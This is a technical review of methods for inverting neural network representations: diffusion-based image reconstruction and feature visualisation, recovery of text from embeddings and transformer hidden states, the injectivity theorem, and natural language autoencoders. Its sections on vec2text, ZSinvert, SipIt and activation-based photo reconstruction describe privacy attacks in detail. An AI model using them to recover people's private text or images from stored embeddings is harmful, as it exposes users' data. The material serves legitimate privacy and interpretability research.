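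In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), Bender, Kunz and colleagues change the procedure to isolate the effect of one feature. They calculate the noise that makes the diffusion model reproduce a given photograph from its vector. They then move the vector along one direction, such as a sparse-autoencoder feature, as far as the range of values seen in real images allows, and decode it with the same noise. Reusing the noise keeps most other details the same, so a viewer can compare two pictures instead of looking for patterns in many random samples. Because no step uses gradients, the method is up to 2,000 times faster than gradient-based alternatives.

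They also check each edit by passing the new picture back through the encoder. An edit counts only if the feature moved in the intended direction and the prediction of the classifier under study changed. One feature that passed this check for a classifier of railway carriages was automatically labelled "tracks", but the edited pictures showed that it responded to a central view along a receding track, not to rails in general.

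In this method, unchanged details are not evidence of what the vector contains, because the noise was calculated from the source photograph. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee a clean division between the vector and the noise. Their check measures only the direction in which one feature moved, so it doesn't rule out that others moved with it.

*Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) instead divides the task by layer. Its model, RevFlow, generates images by sampling each level of the encoder's representation from the level above, down to a shallow level that retains enough detail for an ordinary decoder. If each step were accurate, the same design could also show at which layer the representation stops determining a given detail.

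## Conditioning a diffusion model on a spatial feature map

RCDM's vector is usually an average over all image positions, so it has lost most of the layout. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses the output from just before the averaging, a spatial feature map that still has separate activations for each region of the image. The goal is to produce natural images that the studied network represents in nearly the same way as the source input, rather than exact copies of it. The trained generator takes a few seconds per image and needs no gradients. Its best scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they look. Other methods get closer to a target by using the studied network's gradients during generation, but they are much slower.

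### Steering a frozen generator

Neukirch and colleagues start from MiniSD, a version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion that produces 256×256-pixel images. They freeze its weights and attach a ControlNet, a trainable side network that steers an existing generator with a spatial input such as a depth map.

The side network contains copies of the generator's own blocks. If B is a frozen block, B′ its trainable copy, u the generator's current state and c the encoded feature map, the block's output becomes

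B(u) + Z(B′(u, c))

Z is a convolutional layer whose weights all start at zero, so at first the generator works exactly as it did before. Z can still learn from the first training step, because the gradients of its weights depend on the copy's output, which is not zero. Training therefore starts from a generator that already makes good images, and the model gradually learns what to add.

ResNet-50's last feature map has 7 by 7 positions and 2,048 channels, while MiniSD's internal grid has 32 by 32 positions and 320 channels. Interpolation first enlarges the map to 32 by 32, and a small convolutional network then converts the 2,048 channels into 320. Enlarging the map adds no information, but it preserves the layout, so activations from the top left of the photograph steer the top left of the new image. Every image uses the same text prompt ("a high-quality, detailed, and professional image"),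 so anything specific to the photograph has to come through the feature map.

The side network learns from ImageNet photographs and their feature maps, using the usual diffusion objective of predicting the noise. This objective never compares a generated image's representation with the target, so re-encoding the image and measuring that similarity is a fair test of the result. Each studied network or layer needs its own side network, which took 45 to 60 hours to train on two GPUs. Generating 10,000 images took about 12 hours on one GPU, or just over four seconds each.

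### What the scores measure

Neukirch and colleagues inverted the features of ten validation photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, a newer version of the Swin transformer. They also trained generators on averaged features, copying the average to every position to keep the rest of the method the same.

| Network | Generator receives | Feature cosine | Same top label | FID |
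|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Full map | 0.40 | 63% | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | Full map | 0.61 | 76% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | Full map | 0.57 | 81% | 11.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Average | 0.09 | 22% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | Average | 0.18 | 18% | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | Average | 0.14 | 23% | 36.2 |

Feature cosine is the median cosine similarity, over positions, between the target map and the generated image's map. "Same top label" is the share of generated images for which the network's top prediction matches its top prediction for the source photograph.

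With full maps, the images from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely resembled the photographs, including their colours and fine details. Those from ResNet-50 generally had the right subject and layout but less accurate colours and textures.

All the scores collapsed when the generator received only the average. The drop in feature cosine is partly unavoidable, since averaging discards the location of each activation. Missing layout cannot explain the drop in label match, because ResNet-50's final layer receives only the averaged vector, and an image with exactly the right average would always get the right label. The generator must have failed to use much of the information it received. Bordes and colleagues used similar vectors more successfully in RCDM, so the collapse is evidence only against this way of using an average.

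Label match is also a poor measure of faithfulness to a particular network. If the images reflected what was distinctive about ResNet-50's representation, ResNet-50 should agree best with images made from its own feature maps. Neukirch and colleagues tested each set of images on all three networks:

| Images made from | Label match, ResNet-50 | Label match, ConvNeXt | Label match, SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
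| ResNet-50's maps | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| ConvNeXt's maps | 72% | 76% | 80% |
| SwinV2's maps | 77% | 79% | 81% |

Images made from SwinV2's maps had the highest label match on every network. On ResNet-50, their label match was 77%, compared with 63% for images made from ResNet-50's own maps. This is probably because SwinV2's maps let the generator reproduce more of the photograph, and any good classifier will usually give a good reproduction the same label as the original. Neukirch and colleagues present this transfer between networks as a sign of robustness. It shows that the images have recognisable content, but it also means that label match mostly measures that general content.

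In another control, they gave MiniSD no feature map, only the name of a class and its broader category, such as "a tench, which is a kind of cyprinid". ResNet-50 assigned 68% of the resulting images to the named class, and SwinV2 72%. The 68% is not directly comparable with the 63% for feature maps, because the class-name images are scored against the class in the prompt, while the inverted images are scored against ResNet-50's own prediction for the photograph, which may be wrong or only slightly ahead of another class. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a class name works better than a feature map, but it does show that images can score in this range without containing any information about a particular photograph.

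Feature cosine is more specific, but values of 0.40 to 0.61 are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps are for two photographs of the same class. ResNet-50's feature cosine for the images made from SwinV2's maps would also help. If it were above 0.40, even feature cosine would partly reflect general likeness to the photograph.

Differences in scores between networks need similar caution. Neukirch and colleagues attribute ResNet-50's lower scores mainly to its representation, and a ResNet-50 trained with a newer procedure supports this, reaching a feature cosine of 0.50. But the part of the side network that encodes the feature map matters at least as much. When they replaced the convolutional encoder used for SwinV2's feature maps with an attention-based one, the feature cosine fell from 0.57 to 0.37 and the label match from 81% to 55%. Both are below ResNet-50's scores with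 the original encoder, although SwinV2 itself had not changed.

### Turning down a concept and generating again

A generator of this kind can also show what part of a representation stands for. Neukirch and colleagues split each feature map φ into a sum of parts φᵢ, one for each concept and one for whatever the concepts leave out. Here a concept is a group of directions in activation space that an automatic method has found. To visualise concept c, they reduce its part to a quarter and leave the others alone:

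φ′ = φ − 0.75 φ_c

They then generate one image from φ and one from φ′ with the same random seed, and measure how much each pixel's colour differs between the two. They repeat this with five seeds and take the median difference at each pixel, which gives a map of where the concept affects the image.

Sharing the seed, like reusing the noise in Bender and colleagues' method, keeps most unrelated differences out of the comparison. In the two-number example, a sampler returns (1 + t, 3 − t) for h = 4. Reducing h to 1 with the same t gives (0.25 + t, 0.75 − t), so the difference is (0.75, 2.25) whatever t is. If the second sample had its own t, then more than half the time the change in t would alter the first number by more than the 0.75 due to h.

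For photographs of indigo buntings, a small blue bird, they split ConvNeXt's features into three concepts. The difference maps suggested these correspond to the sky or background, the bird's head and breast, and the branches and leaves. The maps are 256 by 256 pixels and much sharper than the usual alternative, an enlarged coarse grid of activations. However, part of that sharpness comes from the generator. If weakening the background concept also led the generator to change the light on the bird, the bird would appear in the background's map.

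A more serious risk, as with edits to RCDM's vectors, is that the edited feature map may be unlike any in the generator's training data. Perhaps no photograph produces a map with one concept at a quarter of its strength and everything else unchanged. The generator would still return a picture, which may look natural enough to hide the problem.

Two results suggest that this happens in practice. Amplifying concepts worked less well than weakening them, perhaps because the amplified activations were larger than any in training. Neukirch and colleagues also blended the feature maps of two photographs, and the generated image's features usually matched the blend least well when the photographs had equal weight. They say the method needs a way to detect feature maps outside its range. A partial check would be to re-encode each edited image, as Bender and colleagues do, and also confirm that the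 other concepts have stayed the same.

### How much the prior can supply

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, treat inversion as a privacy attack. Some applications run a network's first layers on a phone and send the activations to a server, where an attacker could try to recover the input photograph. The attack uses a pretrained diffusion model. If the attacker knows the network's weights, a search adjusts the diffusion model's starting noise over 1,500 steps until the generated image produces matching activations. Otherwise, the attacker trains an inverter on 4,096 images and their activations to predict suitable starting noise in one pass.

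For layer 36 of ResNet-50, the search achieved an SSIM of 0.88 with the source photographs, compared with 0.67 for the trained inverter and 0.09 for a search over pixels. A diffusion model can therefore greatly improve a reconstruction, but these figures do not measure how much of the added detail came from the activations.

An experiment on layer 48 separates the two sources more clearly. The search failed there, with an SSIM of 0.03. The SSIM rose to 0.54 when Zhang and colleagues gave the diffusion model a short description of the photograph's background, such as "blue sky" or "snow". The activations were the same, so the improvement depended on the description. They had chosen photographs with simple backgrounds, which suited such descriptions. Describing a particular object instead, a yellow pickup beside a road, did not improve the reconstruction.

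They blame the failure without text on information lost in the deep layers. FeatInv's results suggest that this loss doesn't fully explain the failure, since FeatInv produces recognisable images from ResNet-50's last feature map using the same generic prompt for every image. The search may have failed to find an image that fitted the information still present.

Of the two trained inverters, FeatInv starts from random noise and uses the feature map throughout generation, whereas Zhang and colleagues' inverter uses the activations only to choose the starting noise. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) combines the two approaches, using the representation both to set the distribution from which generation starts and to guide the later steps.

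### Using gradients while sampling

Guided diffusion needs no trained inverter, but it is close to optimisation because it uses the studied network's gradients for every new image. Shirahama and colleagues start with an ordinary Stable Diffusion model. At each step, their method estimates the finished image, passes the estimate through the studied network and measures the squared distance between the resulting representation and the target. It uses the gradient of that distance to correct the next denoising step.

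One correction per step is not enough, so the method repeats each of the first five steps 1,000 times and each of the remaining 995 steps eight times. The first five get more repeats because they largely determine the layout. This takes about 13,000 gradient calculations per image, compared with 2,000 steps in the preimage search that Shu ran.

With guided diffusion, the cosine similarity between the target vector and the generated image's vector was always above 0.99 for CLIP's image encoder. FeatInv's scores of 0.40 to 0.61 are not directly comparable, because its target is a whole grid of activations instead of one vector per image. Guided diffusion can be compared directly with RCDM on ResNet-50's averaged vectors, where it came far closer to the target.

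Guided diffusion took about two and a half hours per image for CLIP or ResNet-50, and between four and a half and six and a half hours for a large vision transformer, depending on the GPU. FeatInv needs 90 to 120 GPU-hours of training before it can produce any images. Ignoring differences in hardware, guided diffusion could produce about 40 images for CLIP or ResNet-50 in that time. Guided diffusion therefore takes less compute for a few images from a new network, but FeatInv takes much less for thousands.

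In one example, the generated image matched CLIP's representation of a photograph of a dog with something green around its neck and trees behind it. The image showed all of this, but the dog's legs and tail were badly formed. Shirahama and colleagues infer that CLIP's representation depends little on how a dog's body fits together. The malformed dog is better evidence for this than a strange picture from RCDM would be, because CLIP represents the generated image almost exactly as it represents the photograph. However, the gradient could have achieved part of the match with small patterns that a viewer would not notice, as in an adversarial example.

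Stronger guidance brought the representations closer still but sometimes made the images much less realistic, so Shirahama and colleagues chose a compromise. Even then, some images for the vision transformer contained large black areas.

Measuring the distance also helps to reveal targets that no image can match. CLIP represents captions in the same space as images, so Shirahama and colleagues tried to generate images from caption vectors. The images looked nothing like the photographs the captions described, and their representations remained very far from the targets. The researchers concluded that no real image has a representation like these caption vectors. A FeatInv user would have to re-encode the output to get a similar warning.

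EnergyDPS, the sampler that Zhou and colleagues use for their distributional view, applies gradients in a similar way. Because it is designed for visualisation, it raises the activation of one feature instead of matching a whole representation. The corresponding re-encoding test checks whether the finished image activates that feature. Guidance stops whenever the activation passes a set limit, so that it does not rise far above the values found in real photographs.

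Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and a prompt-based method, DiffExplainer, on 100 features of the image encoder DINOv3. They adjusted the methods to reach similar activations, which averaged 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer. Four people then rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images showed a common theme. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. The raters did not see sets of real photographs for comparison. A clear theme also does not prove that the feature responds to that theme. Proving that would take a prediction test like those in the Tübingen experiments.

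EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image, twice as long as MACO. Zhou and colleagues also list 4,252 seconds for finding the top real images, but this was the time for a full scan of ImageNet, which can cover every feature at once.

In one experiment, adding guidance towards a text describing a great white shark and increasing its strength changed the content of the images markedly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. This shows that a high activation determines little about the rest of the picture. The choice of diffusion model also matters, and a model trained only on faces gave worse images. EnergyDPS pictures therefore show what the feature responds to among the images that a particular diffusion model tends to produce.

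### Searching for a prompt instead of an image

Optimisation can also adjust the text given to a generator instead of the image itself. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, look for

t* = argmax E[a(G(z, t))]

where G is a text-to-image model, t is the prompt, z is the starting noise and a is the activation of the chosen feature. The average E is over different values of z, and the method draws a new z at each step so that the prompt doesn't work for just one starting point. The prompt consists of vectors that take the place of words but need not correspond to real ones.

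The prompt can produce many different images once the search is finished. For the "bee" class of CaffeNet, the images showed flowers without bees, and for "dog sled" they showed dogs, snow and trees without a sled. Pennisi and colleagues interpret these as biases in the classifier. In a study with 100 students, DiffExplainer's images scored 3.08 out of 5 for resemblance to the highlighted parts of real photographs, against 2.40 for images from an older optimisation method. However, the search can get stuck and produce unclear images, depending on the random seed. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, it took 217 seconds per image, more than twice as long as EnergyDPS.

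*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) restricts the search to real words, so the prompt is readable. BERT fills in the blanks of a sentence, and Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence. BERT stays fixed, but gradients from the studied classifier adjust a few vectors placed in front of the sentence, which changes the words BERT fills in. These gradients were too weak to work alone, so the method also keeps the best word found so far for each blank and adjusts the vectors to make BERT more likely to produce it. Finding a prompt takes about ten minutes per class, after which generating 100 images takes seconds.

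To measure the benefit, Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 30 classes and counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class. The average was 75.4 with DEXTER's prompts, 64.7 with the class name alone, and 39.8 with prompts based on captions of DiffExplainer's images. Nearly all of DEXTER's advantage over the class name came from classes where the classifier relied on incidental features such as the background. For those classes, DEXTER's prompts averaged 63.0 and the class name 43.1, compared with 87.9 and 86.4 for the other classes. The search is therefore most useful when a classifier relies on features that can't be inferred from the class name.

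These scores are for whole classes, which usually have names. Features inside a network often do not, and it may be impossible to express them in a prompt. When Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on a DINOv3 feature that seemed to respond to wing-like shapes, the activation reached only 1.4, compared with about 15 for the other methods. DiffExplainer, which is not limited to real words, reached 16.5 on the same feature. But for many features, its images showed different subjects from both the top-ranked photographs and the EnergyDPS images, so a strong activation did not guarantee a representative image.

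## Recovering the input text from hidden states and embeddings

A text is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are only finitely many texts up to a given length. This makes gradient search awkward, because a word cannot change by a small amount, but it also means that a recovered sentence can match the original in every character, whereas an inverted photograph nearly always contains small errors. Shu's inversion of GPT-2 needed the passage itself to compute the derivatives, but other methods can recover text without access to the original.

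### Guessing, re-embedding and correcting

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage. Search systems store embeddings and compare them to find related passages. Some do this on another company's servers without sending the text there. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that the text can often be recovered from its embedding.

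Vec2text uses two trained models to recover text from an embedding. The first, trained on millions of passages and their embeddings, writes an initial guess from the target embedding. The system then embeds this guess with the original encoder. The second model, the corrector, receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two and the guess itself, and writes a new version. The system can repeat the embedding and correction steps many times.

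In one example, the source was a sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass, with his date and place of birth. The first guess had the right name but the wrong day, year and town, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target. The second corrected the year and added that he was a painter and glass artist. The third differed from the source only by a comma, and the fourth matched it exactly.

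Vec2text iterates, but it takes no gradient over the input. It only sends texts to the encoder and receives embeddings, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. It can also use beam search, which keeps several versions at once, generates several corrections of each, and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to the target. For 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open encoder, none of the first guesses was exact. After 50 rounds of correction, 40.6% were exact, and beam search raised this to 92.0%. For an OpenAI encoder, the best rates of exact recovery were 60.9% for texts of about 32 tokens and 8.0% for texts averaging 81 tokens.

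Vec2text hardly depends on its first guess, whereas preimage search on images gives different results from different starting points. Starting from random tokens, vec2text recovered 50.0% of passages exactly, compared with 51.6% from the usual start. Feedback from the encoder matters much more. A version that never embedded its own guesses recovered 4.2% after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the version that did.

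The corrector can also fill in likely words based on its training, as image decoders fill in green grass. A test on clinical notes helps to separate such words from information in the embedding, because the notes used made-up names in place of the patients' real ones. Vec2text recovered 89% of the full names, which general knowledge of medical notes could not have supplied.

Re-encoding similarity is a poor guide here to whether a text was recovered exactly, because a wrong date or a missing comma barely changes the embedding. The average cosine similarity was 0.99 both where vec2text recovered 92% of texts exactly and where it recovered 8%.

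### Inversion without a dedicated model

Vec2text needs a new pair of models for every encoder. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained them for two newer commercial encoders, taking about 60 hours per encoder on five GPUs. With five rounds of correction and no beam search, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. The texts were 60 to 80 characters long. Many of the health questions may have shared stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which would make them easier to guess.

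The recovery rates for GTR-base were 11.1% and 14.8%, far below the 92% from 2023. The encoder is the same, so the gap must come from differences in the texts and training and from the shorter search. A recovery rate therefore depends on the attack as well as the encoder.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removed the need for encoder-specific training with a method called ZSinvert, which builds a sentence one token at a time. An ordinary language model proposes the 30 most likely next tokens for each of 30 partial sentences, and the system embeds all the results and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the target. It then prompts the language model to write sentences similar to the best one and searches again. Finally, a small correction model combines the attempts into one text. This model was trained on inversions of a single encoder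 but also improved the results for three others.

ZSinvert takes about 90 seconds per text and recovers the meaning better than the wording. Its token F1, a measure of word overlap on which 100 means the same words, was between 50 and 60. For GTR, correction raised this score from 32 to 54 but lowered the cosine similarity with the target embedding from 0.94 to 0.87, so the best match to a representation was again not the best reconstruction.

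*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes *ALGEN* and *Zero2Text*, which both translate between embedding spaces. ALGEN fits a linear map from the target encoder's space to that of the attacker's own encoder, for which the attacker has already trained a text generator. Zero2Text trains no generator, and instead has a language model propose sentences, which it scores using a linear map that it keeps updating during the attack.

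Adding noise to stored embeddings offers some protection. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount of noise reduced the overlap between recovered and original word sequences to 13% of its usual level, while search quality fell by only 2%. But they had trained their corrector only on clean embeddings. ZSinvert still worked at a similar noise level, and *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trains inverters for noisy embeddings.

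### Why different prompts give different hidden states

In models such as GPT-2, each layer produces one vector per token, called a hidden state, which depends on that token and all earlier ones. The last token's hidden state therefore depends on the whole prompt. Many of the model's operations lose information when applied to arbitrary vectors, so one might expect different prompts to sometimes produce the same state.

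Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-2, with at least one attention head per block, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness in which a power series describes the function around every point. The common activation function GELU qualifies.
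- The initial parameters come from a probability distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. The steps may use small batches of data.

Let r(s; θ) be the last token's final hidden state for the prompt s, where θ stands for the trained parameters. Then, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

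for all prompts s and s′ up to the maximum length. A function with this property is injective.

A version of the two-number example shows why. Let x₁ and x₂ be whole numbers from 0 to 9, and let h = x₁ + w·x₂. If w = 1, then (1, 3) and (2, 2) both give 4. Two different pairs (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂) give the same h only if w = (y₁ − x₁)/(x₂ − y₂). This ratio can take only finitely many values, so a w drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of them. With w = √2, for example, h = 1 + 3√2 ≈ 5.243 can come only from (1, 3).

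The proof for transformers follows the same pattern. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a real-analytic function of the parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters that separate the two prompts, for instance by making the last position attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the parameters that give at least one pair the same final state also form a set with no volume. Gradient descent cannot map a region of parameters that has volume into a set that has none, so training does not create collisions.

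The theorem concerns the hidden state, and different hidden states can lead to the same answer. Identical answers to different prompts therefore do not disprove it, though a commentary with the same title, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, describes thousands of people posting screenshots of them as counterexamples. *PTP* (2026) works backwards from a model's response, so it looks for any prompt that could have produced that response.

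The theorem does not cover models that use ReLU or quantisation (rounding a model's numbers to save memory), because neither is real-analytic. The commentary goes too far in concluding that such models will not be injective, since the theorem leaves that question open. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) adds that common training practices, such as gradient clipping and low-precision updates, also break the argument that training preserves injectivity. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect injectivity in most deployed models, but does not guarantee it.

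### Recovering the prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, which needs the hidden states at every position in one layer:

1. At the first position, try tokens from the vocabulary one at a time and compute the state that each would produce.
2. Stop when a state matches the observed one, and keep that token.
3. Move to the next position and repeat, with the recovered tokens as the beginning of the prompt.

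For T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, this takes at most T × V trials. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token prompt needs at most about a million trials, compared with 50,000²⁰ possible prompts. Recovery still works when the states contain small errors, provided each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2's hidden states, even when the prompts were random token sequences. The default version took 28 seconds on average, but it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try next, so it is partly an optimisation method. Trying tokens in random order took about 65 minutes and was just as accurate. Gradients therefore only speed up the search, and SipIt recovers the exact tokens because it checks each candidate. HardPrompts, an older gradient-based method, ran for over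 100 minutes without recovering the prompts.

Recovering the prompt from the last state alone is much harder. The theorem implies that this state is enough to determine the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm to future work. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a decoder for this task as part of a method for describing activations in words. They tested whether another model could answer questions about the original text from the reconstruction alone. For texts of up to 64 tokens and states from Llama-3.1-8B, the reconstructions scored 0.42 out of 1 on general meaning and 0.50 on details. Further training that rewarded useful reconstructions raised the scores to 0.59 and 0.62, although 28% of the outputs were then highly repetitive.

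### Looking for collisions

To test the theorem on real models, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, in six language models. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. They compared all the results, more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions.

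The commentary calls this a sanity check, because the threshold is somewhat arbitrary and tests can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. That seems right. The tests could have refuted injectivity in practice, but the main support for it is the theorem.

The growing distances also do not show that later layers separate prompts better. Von Strauss found a similar increase in Llama-3 and Qwen models, but it mostly disappeared after rescaling to account for the larger activations in later layers. The hardest pairs of prompts also became harder to tell apart as the prompts grew longer.

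Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after reducing the models' weights to four bits. When von Strauss rounded the activations instead, a few prompts collided at four bits, mostly in deeper layers, but none did at eight. Rounding activations to four bits leaves far fewer possible states, so two nearby states can round to the same one.

### What an exact answer leaves out

Exact recovery is what matters for privacy, and Nikolaou and colleagues reasonably conclude that storing hidden states is in effect storing the user's text. They also argue that injectivity gives interpretability research a sound foundation, because failing to read something from a state cannot mean that the information is missing.

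Successful recovery is less informative if every layer's last state determines the whole prompt. A perfect decoder would then recover the prompt from every layer, and Nash and colleagues' measure of information would give every layer the same value. Exact recovery could not show where the model resolves the meaning of an ambiguous word, or which layer stops attending to punctuation.

Recovering the text exactly would not show that the model had learned anything. The theorem applies at initialisation, so an untrained transformer also gives every prompt its own state. Guided backpropagation was criticised because it reproduced images even through random weights, and exact text recovery can also work on an untrained model. The recovered text is correct whether or not the model has been trained, but it does not explain what training has produced.

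*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) makes a useful distinction between available and used information. Let V be a fact stated in the prompt, H the hidden state and Y the model's choice of answer. The available information is I(V; H), which measures how much the state reveals about the fact, and the used information is I(V; Y). Their ratio,

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

is 1 if the answer reflects everything the state reveals about V, and close to 0 if the answer ignores it. In an injective model, the last state always reveals as much about V as the prompt does. Whatever distinguishes one such model from another must then lie in how easily later layers can read the information and whether they use it, as with the decodable but unused features of image classifiers.

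*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) compares the directions along which the hidden states of different prompts differ with the directions in which a small change most affects the predicted next token. On a scale where 1 means the two coincide, their similarity ranged from 0.33 to 0.77 across five language models. Some of the information that identifies a prompt therefore lies in directions to which the prediction is not especially sensitive.

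### Reading a set of near-equivalent inputs

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, look for all the inputs that produce nearly the same activation instead of the one input that produces exactly that activation. If f(x) is the activation for input x and z is the activation under study, this set is

B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

where D is a measure of distance and ε is a threshold. One reads B much like a set of RCDM samples, by looking for what its members share.

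In the example with h = x₁ + √2·x₂, exact inversion of 5.243 gives (1, 3), which does not show how h depends on the two numbers. With ε = 0.5, B contains (5, 0), (4, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 4). These inputs show that a larger second number makes up for a smaller first one, which is much closer to an explanation of h.

Listing every possible input is rarely feasible, so Huang and colleagues train a decoder to generate inputs from an activation. They add noise to the activation and make the decoder's choices more random, because otherwise it would tend to reproduce the original input. They then run each generated input through the studied model, measure its distance from z, and sort the inputs by whether that distance is within the threshold. With RCDM, a sample could be far from the target representation without a viewer noticing, but here the measured distance places such a sample outside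 B.

The decoder could still miss whole groups of inputs that belong in B, which would make the activation seem to encode more than it does. Huang and colleagues checked for this in one task by enumerating inputs. They also wrote inputs that contradicted their interpretations, and all fell outside the threshold.

The clearest example is a two-layer transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because "v" occurs eight times before the bar. The distance D is the length of the difference between two activations divided by the length of z. With ε set to 0.1, B contains inputs whose activations differ from z by at most a tenth of z's length.

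For an input in which the model had to count three occurrences of "g", they examined three places in the network:

| Place in the network | Inputs with similar activations |
|---|---|
| At the letter after the bar, after the first layer's attention | All ask about "g", but some with four occurrences are closer than one with three |
| At the same letter, after the rest of the first layer | All ask about "g" and have three occurrences |
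| At the colon, in the second layer | All have three occurrences, but of various letters |

The first layer's attention gathers the count, and the rest of that layer makes it more distinct. The second layer then copies the count to the colon and mostly drops the letter, which the answer does not need. If this small network meets the theorem's assumptions, the state at the colon still determines the entire string. An exact inversion would return the "g" and every other letter in order, but it would not show that the count now stands out.

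Huang and colleagues tested this account by replacing activations with those from an input with one letter changed. Replacing the first layer's attention output at the letter after the bar accounted for the whole change in the answer. Also replacing the second layer's attention output at the colon had almost no further effect, as expected if the count passes from the first output to the second.

They also applied the method to GPT-2 small, using sentences that stop just before a name. In one, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands over a drink, so the missing name is "Mary". For one attention head, all the inputs inside the threshold had the same name in Mary's role, matching earlier findings that this head carries the name to be predicted. But the decoder had learned only from sentences of this kind, so it could not show whether very different sentences would produce the same activation.

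The choice of ε is a weakness because Huang and colleagues vary it until the inputs in B share a coherent idea, so a researcher could stop at the most appealing interpretation. As ε grows, B expands from only the original input to almost every input. In the letter-counting task, the count after the first layer's attention could have looked absent with a larger ε or exact with a smaller one. Reporting how B changes over a range of ε values would be better.

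Distance is also only a proxy for importance, since Bell's comparison suggests that a small difference between activations may strongly affect later layers while a large one may not affect them. The set B describes what dominates the activation, but testing whether the rest of the model uses it requires an intervention like the one in the letter-counting task.

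## Describing activations in words with natural language autoencoders

Readers still have to work out what an activation stands for when they are given a recovered text or a generated picture. A description in words makes this easier. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which learn to write such descriptions without being given correct examples. The descriptions have revealed things about a model that its own output did not. They also contain many false statements, because training rewards descriptions from which the activation can be recovered, whether or not they are true.

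### From labelling units to describing activations

Before NLAs, researchers usually described single units or sparse-autoencoder features in words, based on the examples that activated them most. In 2023, Bills and others automated this labelling for GPT-2's neurons. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, repeat that work's warning that a label can predict a neuron's activations well but describe only a correlate of what activates it, and then fail on different data.

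A label of this kind describes one unit across many inputs, whereas an NLA describes a layer's whole activation at a single token. The NLA therefore doesn't need a list of units or their top examples.

### Training a verbaliser and a reconstructor

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the language model they want to study:

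- The verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with h, suitably rescaled, in the place where the numbers for one word would normally go.
- The reconstructor turns z back into an estimate of the activation, ĥ(z). It keeps only the model's layers up to the one under study, and a trained linear map converts its activation at the last token into the estimate.

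The reconstructor never receives h, so everything it recovers about a particular activation has to come through the words. Training aims to minimise the average squared error

L = E‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

over activations from a large body of text, all rescaled to length 1.

A plain copy of the model produces nonsense when used as the verbaliser, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Opus 4.5 has only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the studied model is doing.

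Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser, since a gradient cannot pass through a choice of words. In the version for openly available models, the verbaliser generates a group of descriptions for each activation, and each description receives the reward −‖h − ĥ(z)‖². Descriptions that score better than the rest of their group become more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor continues to learn to recover h from the latest descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty helps keep the verbaliser close to its warm-started style.

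The reward does not measure whether the text is readable or truthful. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled while reconstruction kept improving.

### What the reconstruction score measures

The standard score is the fraction of variance explained:

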